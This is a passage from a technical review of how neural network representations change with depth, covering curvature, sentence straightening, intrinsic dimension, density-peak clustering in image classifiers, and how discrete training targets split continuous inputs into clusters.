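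One way to test the conjecture is to check midpoints, since the point halfway between two points on a surface is also on the surface if it is flat, but usually not if it is curved. Bengio and colleagues did this with small generative networks, which can turn a hidden activation back into a picture. They trained networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and faces. They then took a picture and one of its neighbours, found the midpoint between them in pixels, in the first layer and in the second layer, and looked at the resulting pictures.

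The midpoint between a face and its 200th-nearest neighbour had two overlapping mouths when computed in pixels, but one mouth when computed in the second layer. With the nearest neighbour, depth made no visible difference, as we would expect if the surface is smooth and therefore looks flat at close range. Deeper midpoints also scored higher on how well they covered a set of real test pictures.

This is only indirect evidence about curvature, because the result also depends on the part of the network that produces the picture. If that part turned every activation into a clean face, midpoints would look plausible even on a strongly curved surface. Bengio and colleagues also conjectured that ordinary data fill more of the space in deeper layers, which would improve the midpoints without any flattening. When they moved between examples of different classes, the pictures from the deeper layers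 almost jumped from one class to the other, which would also happen if the classes formed separate clusters.

"Flat" can also mean convex rather than straight. *Deep Directed Generative Autoencoders* (2014) describes the same effect in networks trained on digits, and explains it as each class coming closer to a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A solid ball is convex but a ring is not, so a class that becomes flatter in this sense becomes more like a blob.

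Brahma, Wu and She (2016) estimated curvature itself in *Why Deep Learning Works*. They trained deep belief networks, one of the two types that Bengio and colleagues used, on face images and on a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. They concluded that the surface flattens with depth. They estimated distances along the surface by hopping from each point to its neighbours. Kaufman and Azencot caution that such estimates may be unreliable when the points are sparse and the space has many dimensions. A hop may then cut across from one turn of the roll to the next, making the surface seem flatter than it is.

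*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still uses this idea to explain the value of depth. It describes a procedure in which each layer flattens the surface around one point and keeps the result consistent with the rest of the data. The procedure shows that a stack of layers can flatten a curved surface, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces layers that do this.

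### Straighter sentences

Other work studies sequences, such as the frames of a video. Pixels change in complicated ways even when an object moves steadily, so the next frame is hard to extrapolate. Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli (2019), in *Perceptual straightening of natural videos*, proposed that the visual system turns such a sequence into a straighter one, so that continuing the line predicts what comes next. Their experiments with human viewers supported this, but they found no straightening in AlexNet, a network trained to classify images. They suggested that straightening may appear only in systems that learn to predict.

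In *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) ran 8,408 sentences through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and averaged the turning angle from token to token. The angle fell from the first layer to the middle layers in every sentence. After that it stayed low in some sentences and rose again in others. The researchers think it rises again because the model has to convert its activations back into words. In an untrained copy of the model, the angle did not change systematically with depth.

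Straightening also increased with model size and, up to a point, with the amount of training text. A small model trained on a million words barely straightened its sentences. Training on 10 million words increased the straightening, and 100 million increased it more, but a billion words did not increase it further.

Two further results connect straightness with prediction. In the middle layers, sentences with more predictable words were straighter. And when GPT-2 XL continued a sentence from its first three tokens, its version was straighter than the human original. The second result may follow from the first, because the model always generated its most probable next token, which makes sentences predictable.

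The average drop in curvature in the largest model is on the order of ten degrees, which is small next to the 120 degrees typical of random points, so a sequence can straighten by this much and still zigzag. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) questions whether models extrapolate along a line at all. It reports that at the predictive layer, the direction of one step barely carries over to the next, and concludes that the model computes each word nearly afresh.

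More recent models show the same fall and late rise. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, followed the Pythia models through training. In the largest model they studied, which has a billion parameters, layers 4 to 15 of 16 developed lower curvature than the first few layers and the last one. The differences were again small. The interquartile range of curvature across layers grew during training from 0.015 to 0.060 radians, or from about 1 to 3 degrees.

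### Straightening depends on the text

Hosseini and colleagues examined whether straightening occurs whenever a model predicts well. In Gemma 2 27B, the trajectories of ordinary narrative passages were straightest in layers 15 to 25. The straightening was much weaker when they shuffled the tokens.

They then placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model random walks in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. The model had to infer the grid from the walks. As the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model got better at predicting which words could come next, and new five-word walks became straighter in the middle layers. The two changes correlated almost perfectly (0.99 for the scores the model gave to valid next words), although that figure was calculated from only five context lengths.

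A harder version of the experiment supports the idea that straightening reflects the grid and not just familiar word pairs. Each position on a hidden 4 × 4 grid could produce any of four words, and the walks initially left out certain pairs of words. When those pairs later appeared, the model predicted them fairly well, and the sequence was still straighter than after a short context.

Question-and-answer tasks gave a different result. The researchers listed countries with their capitals in a fixed format and analyzed only the cases the model answered correctly. With more examples, curvature fell in the fixed formatting between question and answer. It rose in the questions after the first example and did not change in the answers. In a set of riddles, curvature in the answers rose with more examples. So a model can solve a task without curvature falling in the part of the text where it gives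 the solution.

Position within a sentence also matters. He et al. found that straightening in Qwen3-4B is concentrated at the last word, both from word to word and from layer to layer. An average over the whole sentence therefore mixes the strong effect at that word with weaker effects at the others.

### A circle in a random network

The opposing evidence begins with networks that have learned nothing. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated what happens to a circle of inputs in a wide network with random weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a random matrix, adds random constants and applies a function φ to every number. Two quantities determine the result:

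χ₁ = σ² × average of φ′(h)²
χ₂ = σ² × average of φ″(h)²

Here σ² sets the size of the random weights, and h is the number to which φ is applied. The first quantity, χ₁, describes how much a layer stretches small distances. The second, χ₂, describes how much φ bends and is zero if φ is a straight line. If L is the length of the curve and κ its curvature, both adjusted for the width of the layer, then from one layer to the next

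new L² = χ₁ × old L²
new κ² = (old κ²) / χ₁ + 3χ₂ / χ₁²

The first term for curvature reflects stretching, which makes a curve gentler. The second term is the new bending that φ adds.

When χ₁ is greater than 1, the network is in what Poole and colleagues call the chaotic regime. Neighbouring points move apart and the curve's length grows exponentially with depth. Stretching keeps reducing the curvature while φ keeps adding to it, so the curvature settles at a constant value. When χ₁ is less than 1, the network is in the ordered regime. Neighbouring points converge and the circle shrinks towards a point, so its curvature grows without limit.

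Curvature alone is therefore a poor guide to how tangled the curve is. A better one is the total turning, the angle through which the curve's direction turns over its whole length. It is 360 degrees for a circle of any size. In this model it equals κ times L, and multiplying the two rules gives

new (κL)² = old (κL)² + (3χ₂ / χ₁) × old L²

The last term cannot be negative, so a random network of this kind never reduces the total turning. The table shows how a circle changes through ten layers, using round numbers for illustration, with all results expressed as multiples of the starting value.

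| Type of layer | Length | Curvature | Total turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement only (χ₁ = 2, χ₂ = 0) | 32 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Chaotic (χ₁ = 2, χ₂ = 1) | 32 | 1.2 | 39 |
| Ordered (χ₁ = 0.5, χ₂ = 0.25) | 0.03 | 64 | 2 |

The chaotic network tangles the circle thoroughly but raises its curvature by only about a fifth. The ordered network raises the curvature 64-fold, mostly by shrinking the circle. Poole and colleagues' formulas closely matched their simulations of networks with 1,000 units per layer.

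Their paper also describes a form of flattening. A linear readout separates two classes with a flat border, but in the input space that border is a curved surface, and some of its curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers in between. The network therefore flattens the border between classes while it bends the curve of data. DiCarlo and Cox's idea of untangling requires only a flat border, so it can be right even if the data become more curved.

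### Photographs in trained networks

Kaufman and Azencot measured curvature in networks trained to classify photographs. Their measure, the mean absolute principal curvature, describes how sharply a small patch around one picture bends. In ResNet18, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this curvature rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the last layer, a factor of almost 19,000.

Curvature rose steeply in the first layers, stayed around 0.1 through most of the network, and jumped at the output. The researchers found this pattern in six networks of two types, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the larger ImageNet dataset, ResNet50's curvature also generally increased with depth, but the final jump was small.

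The final rise depends on training. In untrained VGG-type networks, curvature matched the trained networks' for about the first half of the layers, then dropped to almost zero. In untrained ResNets, it stayed constant until a sharp drop at the last layer. During training, the gap in curvature between the last two layers grew along with accuracy. Networks with larger gaps relative to their average curvature were also generally more accurate.

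Training with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training pictures, reduced the curvature about tenfold in most layers of ResNet50, but curvature still jumped at the end of the network.

The drop in untrained networks seems to contradict Poole and colleagues, whose random networks maintain or increase curvature. The choice of φ may explain the difference. Poole and colleagues used a smooth function that bends everywhere, whereas VGG and ResNet use one made of two straight pieces joined at zero. Across a small enough patch, each input to φ may stay on one piece, in which case the layer acts on the patch as a linear map and adds no bending.

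#### What a linear last layer can do

The final jump in ResNet18 is harder to interpret than it looks, because the network's last layer is purely linear. A linear map cannot bend a flat sheet, but it can sharpen an existing bend by shrinking the sheet or squeezing it in one direction. For example, squeezing a circle of radius 1 to a tenth of its width raises the curvature at the two tips from 1 to 100.

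The score also depends on the layer's width, because it averages over all directions perpendicular to the curve. In the usual design of ResNet18, this last step reduces 512 numbers to 10 for CIFAR-10. If a curve bends in only one direction, that reduction alone would raise its score 57-fold, from 1/511 to 1/9 of its curvature, without changing its shape. The score actually rises about thirtyfold, from roughly 0.1 to 3.0.

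This arithmetic can't fully explain the result, because untrained networks narrow in the same way and their curvature falls. Training must therefore affect how much bending remains in the ten final numbers. But the jump shows that the last layer concentrates existing bends, not that it creates new ones. Kaufman and Azencot suggest that pictures gather near others of their class in highly curved peaks. If so, curvature may rise partly because clusters tighten.

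Curvature may change differently with depth in language models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a flat sheet to each activation's nearest neighbours and measures the share of their variance that lies outside it. This share is about 0.00001 and broadly stable from layer to layer. It is a ratio, so doubling all the activations does not change it, but it does depend on how many dimensions the sheet has. A few dozen neighbours can vary in only a few dozen directions, so a sheet with nearly that many dimensions would leave little variance outside it, whatever shape the neighbours form.

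### Curvature as a guide to where distances grow

*Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow*, by Hehl, von Renesse and Weber (2025), uses another kind of curvature altogether. The researchers connect each activation to its nearest neighbours, which gives a graph. For two connected points u and v they compute

curvature(u, v) = 1 − W / d

where d is the distance between the points, counted in steps on the graph, and W is the average distance one has to move u's neighbours to turn them into v's neighbours. If u and v sit in the same tight group, they share many neighbours, W is small and the curvature is positive. If they form a bridge between two groups, their neighbours are far apart. For two connected points with W = 2, the curvature is −1.

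Ricci flow is a geometric process that shrinks a surface where this type of curvature is positive and expands it where it is negative. To see whether layers do something similar, Hehl and colleagues trained more than 20,000 small networks to tell two classes apart, such as the digits 1 and 7 or photographs of cars and planes. For each data point, they correlated the curvature around it at each layer with the change in its distance to its neighbours at the next layer.

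On the real data sets, the average correlation ranged from −0.27 to −0.76, depending on the data and the network, and the correlation was negative for 73% to 99% of the points. Neighbours in tight groups stayed closer together than neighbours across bridges. The groups increasingly matched the two classes, again as we would expect if clusters are forming.

The word "flow" may overstate what the experiment can show. If changes in distance are also counted in steps on the graph, as the paper's notation implies, connected points start one step apart and cannot get closer, so tight groups would hold together instead of shrinking. Even a layer that rewired the graph partly at random would separate fewer pairs within a tight group than across a bridge, so some of the negative correlation may come from the method. But training clearly adds to it, because the correlation became more negative early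 in training.

Hehl and colleagues also proved that in very wide networks with random weights, linear layers leave the graph of nearest neighbours unchanged with high probability, so the reshaping must come from the nonlinear step between layers. They studied only small data sets and simple feed-forward networks, and have not yet tested convolutional networks such as ResNet.

This curvature also does not measure the bends that matter for a path of concept values. In the smooth geometry it is based on, a sheet of paper rolled into a tube still has zero curvature, because distances along the paper stay the same. A single curve has no curvature of this kind however much it twists, so the result is more relevant to clusters than to paths.

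### Do the measurements conflict?

These results concern different shapes, so they don't contradict each other. The table lists what each group measured and whether the value would change if a layer only doubled every activation.

| Source | What bends | Change with depth | Does doubling change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Fedorenko | Sequence of tokens in a sentence | Falls to the middle layers, then often rises | No |
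| Poole and colleagues | Circle of inputs, random network | Settles at a constant or keeps rising | Yes, it halves |
| Kaufman and Azencot | Small patch around a photograph | Rises, levels off, rises again | Yes, it halves |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* | Neighbourhood of an activation | Stable | No |
| Pandey and colleagues | Route of a prompt through the layers | Highest at about 20% to 45% of depth | Yes, the doubling adds a step to the route |

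The last row shows most clearly that the measures are independent. Pandey and colleagues found that routes turn most sharply in the first half of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. Routes turned by 41 to 48 degrees on average for prompts that require reasoning, and by 15 to 18 degrees for prompts that differ only in wording. In Gemma 2 27B, sentences are straightest at a similar depth, in layers 15 to 25 of 46. So sentences may become straighter from word to word in the same part of a network where each prompt's route bends most, but no study has found both in the same model.

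*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) supports the view that these routes have real structure. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other. Compared with routes made of such steps, the routes of tokens in 100 sentences had more turns below 80 degrees and more above 100, and were longer relative to the straight line between their ends.

Rescaling could account for part of the rise in curvature for photographs, but not for the straightening of sentences, since turning angles don't depend on overall scale. Uneven rescaling can change the angles, and a few coordinates in a language model can be far larger than all the others. In the extreme case, only one coordinate matters and every turn is either 0 or 180 degrees. Three unrelated points on a line reverse direction two times out of three, so the average turn is 120 degrees, the same as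 for unrelated points in many dimensions. A dominant coordinate would straighten a sentence if it rose steadily from word to word, for example by tracking position in the text. But it would then straighten shuffled text just as much, and Hosseini and colleagues found that shuffled text straightens less.

### One concept followed through the layers

None of these measurements follows the curve of a single concept, such as distance or the day of the week, through a trained network. The words of a sentence differ in many concepts at once, and a patch around a photograph does not correspond to any single concept. Poole and colleagues did follow a circle, which varies in a single variable, through every layer, but their networks were untrained.

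Direct measurements of how curvature changes with depth are hard to find, even in papers from 2025 and 2026. The closest paper is *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which studied the nearly straight position codes in the robot controller MolmoBot. For successive layers of the vision-language model, it plots how much of the shift in activation is not explained by a linear function of the hand's or target's movement. If this amount is small, the same movement has nearly the same effect everywhere, as it would in a flat space. But the paper describes how straight movements bend at just one layer per variable, the best one (layer 20 for the hand and layer 21 for the target), so it doesn't establish whether earlier layers straightened an initially curved code.

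Researchers fitted weekday rings at layers 2 and 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, but the two rings belong to different tokens, so comparing their curvature would not show how either one changes between those layers. A proper test would keep the token and the set of values fixed, compute turning angles from the full activations at every layer, and compare them with the angles for the same values in shuffled order.

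## Do representations spread, merge or split with depth?

Besides conjecturing that deeper layers unfold the data, Bengio and colleagues expected likely points to fill a larger share of the space in deeper layers, so that a move from one class to another would cross less empty space. If so, separate clusters should move closer together with depth. Later measurements of a large image classifier fit this in the first part of the network, where separate density peaks merge into one, but not in the last part, where that peak splits into many.

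### The volume conjecture

The idea came from networks that generate pictures by taking many small random steps through pixel space or a hidden layer and turning each position into a picture. In pixel space, this random walk tends to get stuck. For example, a photograph and its negative may both be plausible, but halfway between them every pixel is the same grey, so a walk that avoids implausible pictures will rarely get from one to the other. If a deeper layer has one coordinate for "normal or negative", the walk can get across by changing only that coordinate.

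Bengio and colleagues tested this on the small two-layer networks they had used for midpoints. They added random noise to the activation of a real picture and scored the resulting pictures by how well they covered a set of test pictures. Pictures made with noise in the second layer scored better than those made with noise in the first layer or in the pixels. This is a harder test than midpoints because noise moves the activation in every direction, not only towards other real pictures.

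In a short sequence of pictures, random walks in the second layer visited more classes of face than walks in the first. With handwritten digits, a first-layer walk stayed on the same digit, while a second-layer walk moved from digit to digit.

Movement between classes became easier without making the classes harder to tell apart. In one of the two types of network, a linear classifier misread 8.3% of the digits when it received only the pixels, 2.0% when it also received the first layer, and 1.7% with the second.

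These tests are indirect because they don't measure the activations themselves. The noise had the same absolute size at every depth, so a layer whose activations lie further apart would be less affected by it. The part of the network that produces the picture may also remove some of the noise.

### Estimated dimension rises, then falls

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated how many dimensions the activations fill from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. They ran 500 photographs from each of seven ImageNet categories through 14 trained image classifiers. In the VGGs and ResNets, the average estimate for a category rose to between 100 and 120 at 20% to 40% of the way through the network, then fell.

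In the last hidden layer, a larger sample from all categories gave dimension estimates from about 12 for ResNet152 to 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower dimension tended to make fewer errors on new pictures (correlation 0.94).

The fall depends on the network learning something that generalises. In an untrained network, the profile was almost flat. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the estimate grew in the network's second half.

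The rise seems to depend on the input. The same small network showed no early rise with ordinary digits. The researchers then brightened each picture by a random amount, which stretched the data along one direction and cut the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these pictures showed a rise followed by a fall. The researchers suggest that early layers remove irrelevant variation, such as brightness, that had hidden the other dimensions.

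*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) also points out that multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor makes the estimate fall to 1, however many dimensions there are. In the paper's artificial data, the estimate fell steadily with depth.

#### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the early rise cannot be a rise in the true dimension. Their proof covers layers that stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, as most common types of layer do.

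The share of inputs within a small distance r of a point is roughly proportional to rᵈ, where d is the dimension. After the layer, all of those inputs lie within Kr of the new point. If the new dimension is d′, then, leaving out constant factors,

(Kr)^d′ ≥ rᵈ

For very small r, this is possible only if d′ is no larger than d.

For language models, the true dimension is zero, because there are only countably many possible texts and so their activations are separate points. But the proof concerns arbitrarily small distances, whereas an estimate uses the distances between actual data points. A ribbon 1 metre long and 1 millimetre wide looks like a line if the points on it are centimetres apart. If a layer stretches it to a width of 10 centimetres, the same points look like a sheet. The stretching raises the estimated dimension, although the ribbon had two dimensions before and after.

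Schulte and Rügamer found this kind of change in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They recorded the activation at the last token of each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. In the early layers, distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1. For example, if every point had its two nearest neighbours at distances 1 and 1.2, the estimate would be 5.5. Adding 1 to both distances would raise it to 10.5.

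The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is shared among directions. So in early layers the activations move farther apart and spread over more directions. In later layers the variance concentrates in fewer directions again, even though the activations keep getting longer.

#### The data set matters too

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, repeated the measurement with 11 data sets and six networks. On average, the peak came 57% of the way through the network for ordinary pictures and 35% for medical scans. They attribute the difference to simpler features in medical scans.

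That contrast is fragile. Networks trained on ImageNet peaked at 40%, as did those trained on three of the seven medical sets, and the medical average is also 40% without the prostate scans, which peaked at 5%. The other result is firmer. Across data sets, the height of the peak correlated at 0.89 with the estimated dimension of the raw images.

### From one peak to hundreds

Dimension alone does not show whether the activations form one cloud or several. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020) counted density peaks in the activations of ResNet152, a classifier with more than 150 layers. They used 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes.

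| Layer | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly for light and dark pictures |
| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two, one with more animals and one with more artefacts |
| 148 | Several, including insects, birds, ships and buildings |
| 153 (output) | Many, mostly for individual classes |

The first 34 layers therefore erase the gap between light and dark pictures, which is useless for naming objects. This part of the network fits the volume conjecture. But the single peak at layer 34 is a roughly spherical cloud rather than a compact blob, with most pictures far from its centre. The few near the centre are neighbours of almost every other picture, and one was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 others. These central pictures tend to be very simple, such as a dot on a plain background.

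The peaks at layer 97 also matched the division between animals and artefacts only loosely, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The peaks did not match the 300 classes at all until after layer 142, when the score for classes rose to 0.55.

#### How abrupt the split is

Doimo and colleagues measured how abrupt the change was by following each picture's 30 nearest neighbours. From the early layers to layer 142, about 95% of these neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next. Just after layer 142, only 55% did. The share of neighbours from the picture's own class rose from 10% to 72% in the last few layers. In ten other image classifiers, this share also stayed flat for many layers and then rose late.

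Under the law of data separation, peaks could appear suddenly even if every layer separated the classes by the same factor. The reshuffling of neighbours is better evidence of a real jump. The network's design may explain some of the reshuffling, because layer 142 ends a main stage and the next stage processes the picture at a lower resolution.

The change can happen earlier. Doimo's thesis reports that the peaks of a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, appear more gradually and are already present in the middle of the network. Doimo and colleagues also found smoother changes with simpler data sets, such as handwritten digits, which lack ImageNet's hierarchy of categories.

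#### Peaks that keep their family relations

The output of ResNet152 still reflects the order of the splits. When the researchers joined the class peaks in order of the density between them, the animals formed something close to a biological family tree. Mammals separated from other animals first, and similar breeds of dog separated last. Complete neural collapse would have put all the classes equally far apart, so this network was far from complete collapse, even on its training images.

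### Transformers trained without labels

Dimension also rises and then falls with depth in transformers that learn to fill in or continue their input. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) examined three sizes of ESM-2, which models protein sequences, and three of iGPT, which predicts pictures one pixel at a time. They averaged the activations over each sequence, so each point represents a whole protein or picture.

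In ESM-2, the estimated dimension peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the network, with higher peaks in larger models. It then fell to a plateau between 5 and 7 and rose again near the output. In iGPT, it peaked at 25 to 32 and dropped to about 22 at 40% of the network's depth. The two larger versions then had a second, lower peak.

A protein's nearest neighbours changed most where the dimension was high. Around the first peak in ESM-2, about half of them stayed the same from one layer to the next, compared with more than 90% on the plateau of the larger models. During training, the peak formed first, and the dimension on the plateau fell later, as information about protein families emerged.

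Valeriani and colleagues found the most useful information about protein families and image classes in the low-dimensional layers after the first peak in dimension. Doimo found that the density peaks in iGPT do not correspond to ImageNet categories, even though an image's nearest neighbours tended to share its class in the middle of the network, near the minimum in dimension. A layer can therefore group similar inputs locally without leaving empty space around each group.

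Dimension and meaning are related differently in language models. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models on three data sets and found that each had a range of layers with high-dimensional activations. In these layers, the activations first captured a full linguistic analysis of the text and first became useful for other tasks. They could also be used to predict the activations of other models. Models in which this range began earlier predicted text better.

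Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that layers with a higher estimated dimension generally predicted people's brain responses to language better. They also found that the first phase of processing took up fewer layers as training went on.

Useful information appears near the peak in dimension in language models, but after it in the protein and image models. These findings only partly conflict, because Cheng and colleagues looked for where activations first become useful, and Valeriani and colleagues for where they are most useful. Even so, a fall in dimension is not reliable evidence that a network is forming concepts.

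### The spread of a single concept

The profiles above describe whole data sets or large categories. Researchers have also tracked narrower concepts through the layers. The results depend on whether the input already contains the concept or the network has to infer it.

#### Activation ranges of single neurons

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied individual numbers in the activation, which they call neurons. They sorted texts by topic, sentiment or emotion and plotted each neuron's values for each label. The values for one label usually formed a bell-shaped curve. The same neuron often responded to several labels, each with its own range of values.

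In GPT-2, the ranges for different labels overlapped heavily in early layers and began to separate at about layers 5 to 6. As depth increased, the kurtosis for a single label approached 3, the value for a Gaussian. The researchers had fine-tuned this GPT-2, so the fine-tuning itself may have pushed the labels apart.

This is only weak evidence that each label forms a single cloud. Besides kurtosis, Haider and colleagues used a test that accepts any distribution whose cumulative curve stays within 10% of a Gaussian's. Two equal Gaussian clouds with centres three standard deviations apart would pass, because their combined curve differs from a Gaussian's by only about 6%, even though they have two distinct peaks. A single neuron is also just one projection of the activation, and separate clusters can overlap in one projection.

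The ranges affect the output. Suppressing a label only within its own range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other labels than silencing the whole neuron.

Values near the edge of a range sometimes came from texts that mixed topics. For one neuron in Llama 3.2 3B, typical science and technology stories had values near the middle of the range, and stories about wireless internet subscription prices had values near the upper end. The paper shows only a few examples, but they suggest that a text can lie between two topics even though topics have no natural order.

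#### Pictures separate and words overlap

*Capsule Lens* measures a concept's span, the largest angle between any of its activations and their average direction. While a CLIP network learned to relate pictures to captions, the spans of visual concepts grew in blocks 2 to 8 but shrank in the last block, where the typical span fell from about 67 to 44 degrees. Because the span depends on the most extreme activation, a few unusual pictures can make a tight concept look wide.

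The same paper measures what share of the activations inside a concept's region belong to that concept, when half of all test examples do. In several image networks this share rose sharply towards the last layers, but it averaged only 50% to 55% over all layers, so through most of the networks' depth the regions hardly separated one visual concept from another.

In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the score fell with depth, most sharply for concepts defined by particular words. This agrees with the BERT results, where visible words became less separable as the layers added context. By contrast, the topic of a news story or the object in a photograph becomes distinct only after the network has combined many parts of the input.

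#### One concept, two directions

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how far apart two groups of texts lie at each layer, for example texts that do and do not express certainty. The measure is the distance between the two centroids divided by the typical spread of the groups:

S = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √( (r₁² + r₂²) / 2 )

where r₁ and r₂ are the root-mean-square radii. A small S does not mean that the groups overlap, because the radius adds up small deviations in many directions.

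Across 35 language models and seven concepts, S often rose, fell and rose again. In Pythia-1.4B, S for the order of events in time peaked at 17% of depth and reached a higher peak at 50%. In GPT-2 XL, the main peak came at 27% of depth for negation and 94% for credibility. The concepts did not reach their main peaks in a consistent order across models. In 29 of the models, the median correlation with the average order was only 0.05.

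The line between the two centroids also points in different directions at different depths. Henry compared its directions at the shallow and deep maxima in 34 combinations of concept and model. The average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, or angles of about 83 to 66 degrees. Random directions would have a cosine near 0.02, so the two directions are related but far from the same.

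It is not clear whether the network builds two separate representations or gradually rotates one. The sharpest changes in direction did not reliably coincide with the dips in separation. Some averages come from very few models, only four for credibility. Still, the result is a reason not to follow a concept through the layers along one fixed direction, since its two groups could seem to merge there when they have moved apart along a different direction.

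### How a class can merge while the layer splits

The cloud for one class can lose peaks while the whole layer gains them. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one for brightness and one for the animal in the picture. The data contain equal numbers of light cats, dark cats, light dogs and dark dogs, and each group is a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1. Two such clouds have separate peaks only if their centres are more than 2 apart.

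| Layer | Distance from light to dark | Distance from cats to dogs | Peaks among cats | Peaks among all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

From the early layer to the middle one, the light and dark pictures merge, both among the cats and overall. From the middle layer to the late one, the dogs move away from the cats, so the layer as a whole gains a second peak while the cats keep their single one. Along the line from cats to dogs in the late layer, the kurtosis is 3 for the cats alone and 1.4 for all the pictures together. Gaussian-like values for each label in GPT-2 therefore don't rule out several peaks in the layer as a whole.

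This change may not show up in measures of the whole layer. The early and late layers in the example have the same number of peaks and the same overall spread, a root-mean-square radius of 3.4. Only sorting the pictures by animal reveals that the radius of the cat cloud falls from 3.3 to 1.5. Similarly, the input and layer 97 of ResNet152 both have two main peaks, but the input's peaks mostly reflect brightness, while those in layer 97 mostly reflect what the picture shows.

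An ordered concept, such as distance, need not split in this way. If a robot's camera images include every distance to a target, the cloud for each distance could shrink almost to a point while the clouds together still formed an unbroken curve. Doimo and colleagues found their peaks using photographs of separate kinds of object, with few images that fall between kinds. To find out whether distances or dates also split into separate clusters with depth, researchers would have to count peaks at every layer using inputs that cover the whole scale evenly.

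## How the training target decides the shape in the last layers

A classifier and a robot controller can receive the same images, but the classifier learns to output a label and the controller learns to output numbers. One proposal is that this difference decides the shape of concept values near the output. Discrete targets would split a curve of inputs into clusters, while continuous targets would preserve the curve.

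### Categories from continuous inputs

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) studied the discrete case in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*. They trained small networks to answer yes-or-no questions about two angles. Each network receives the cosine and sine of both angles, so the possible inputs form a torus, a surface with two independent loops. An angle counts as "on" from 0 to 180 degrees and "off" otherwise. Depending on the task, the correct answer is "yes" if both angles are on (AND), if at least one is on (OR), or if exactly one is on (XOR).

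The researchers calculated how far the activation moves when an angle on the torus changes slightly. This local measure of distance, called the pullback metric, was large in the hidden layer near the boundaries between on and off and small elsewhere. At the output, it was large only where the answer changes. The hidden layer therefore turns each angle into something close to an on/off value, and the output step combines the two values. AND and OR networks showed the same pattern when the inputs came from a flat plane.

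#### Six points on a circle

A simplified AND network shows how this works. The first angle takes six values, from −75 to 75 degrees in steps of 30, with the boundary at 0. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are all 0.52 apart.

The trained XOR networks gave the cosines weights close to zero, because the sine alone shows whether an angle is on. The hidden unit then applies tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. With an illustrative weight of 3, its value for the first angle θ is

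a = tanh( 3 sin θ )

Another unit computes b from the second angle in the same way, and the output is

y = tanh( 3 (a + b − 1) )

which is positive only if both angles are clearly on. The table follows the gaps between neighbouring points, taking b as 1 when the second angle is on and −1 when it is off.

| Stage | −15° to 15° | 15° to 45° | 45° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the circle | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
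| Sine of the angle | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Hidden layer | 1.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Output, second angle on | 1.92 | 0.03 | 0.0007 |
| Output, second angle off | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 0.0006 |

The hidden layer widens the gap across the boundary and nearly closes the outermost gap. If the second angle is on, the output step makes this difference larger. If it is off, the answer is "no" whatever the first angle is, so all six points end up almost in the same place.

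Every step is continuous, so the curve is never actually cut, and angles close enough to 0 can produce any value between its two ends. If angles are spread evenly from −90 to 90 degrees, about 33% of them have hidden values between −0.9 and 0.9. With the second angle on, only 11% have output values in that range. The curve then has two dense ends joined by a thinly populated path, which a small sample could easily miss.

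The network does lose some information completely. Angles of 80 and 100 degrees have the same sine, so the hidden layer folds the circle flat and maps both angles to the same point, after which no later layer can distinguish them.

#### One target, several hidden geometries

The training target only partly determines what happens before the output. XOR networks with one or two hidden layers reached similar accuracy. In the networks with two, the first hidden layer made the angles nearly discrete, and the rest of the network computed the XOR. A single hidden layer had to do both, and its sensitivity rose and fell in a more complicated pattern.

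The starting weights mattered even more. Networks that began with small random weights learned to ignore the cosines, while those that began with large ones kept a nearly random, high-dimensional arrangement in the hidden layer, without the orderly stretching at the boundaries. Both groups learned the task and had similar outputs on the training data, but only the networks with small starting weights gave the right answers for a part of the torus left out of training.

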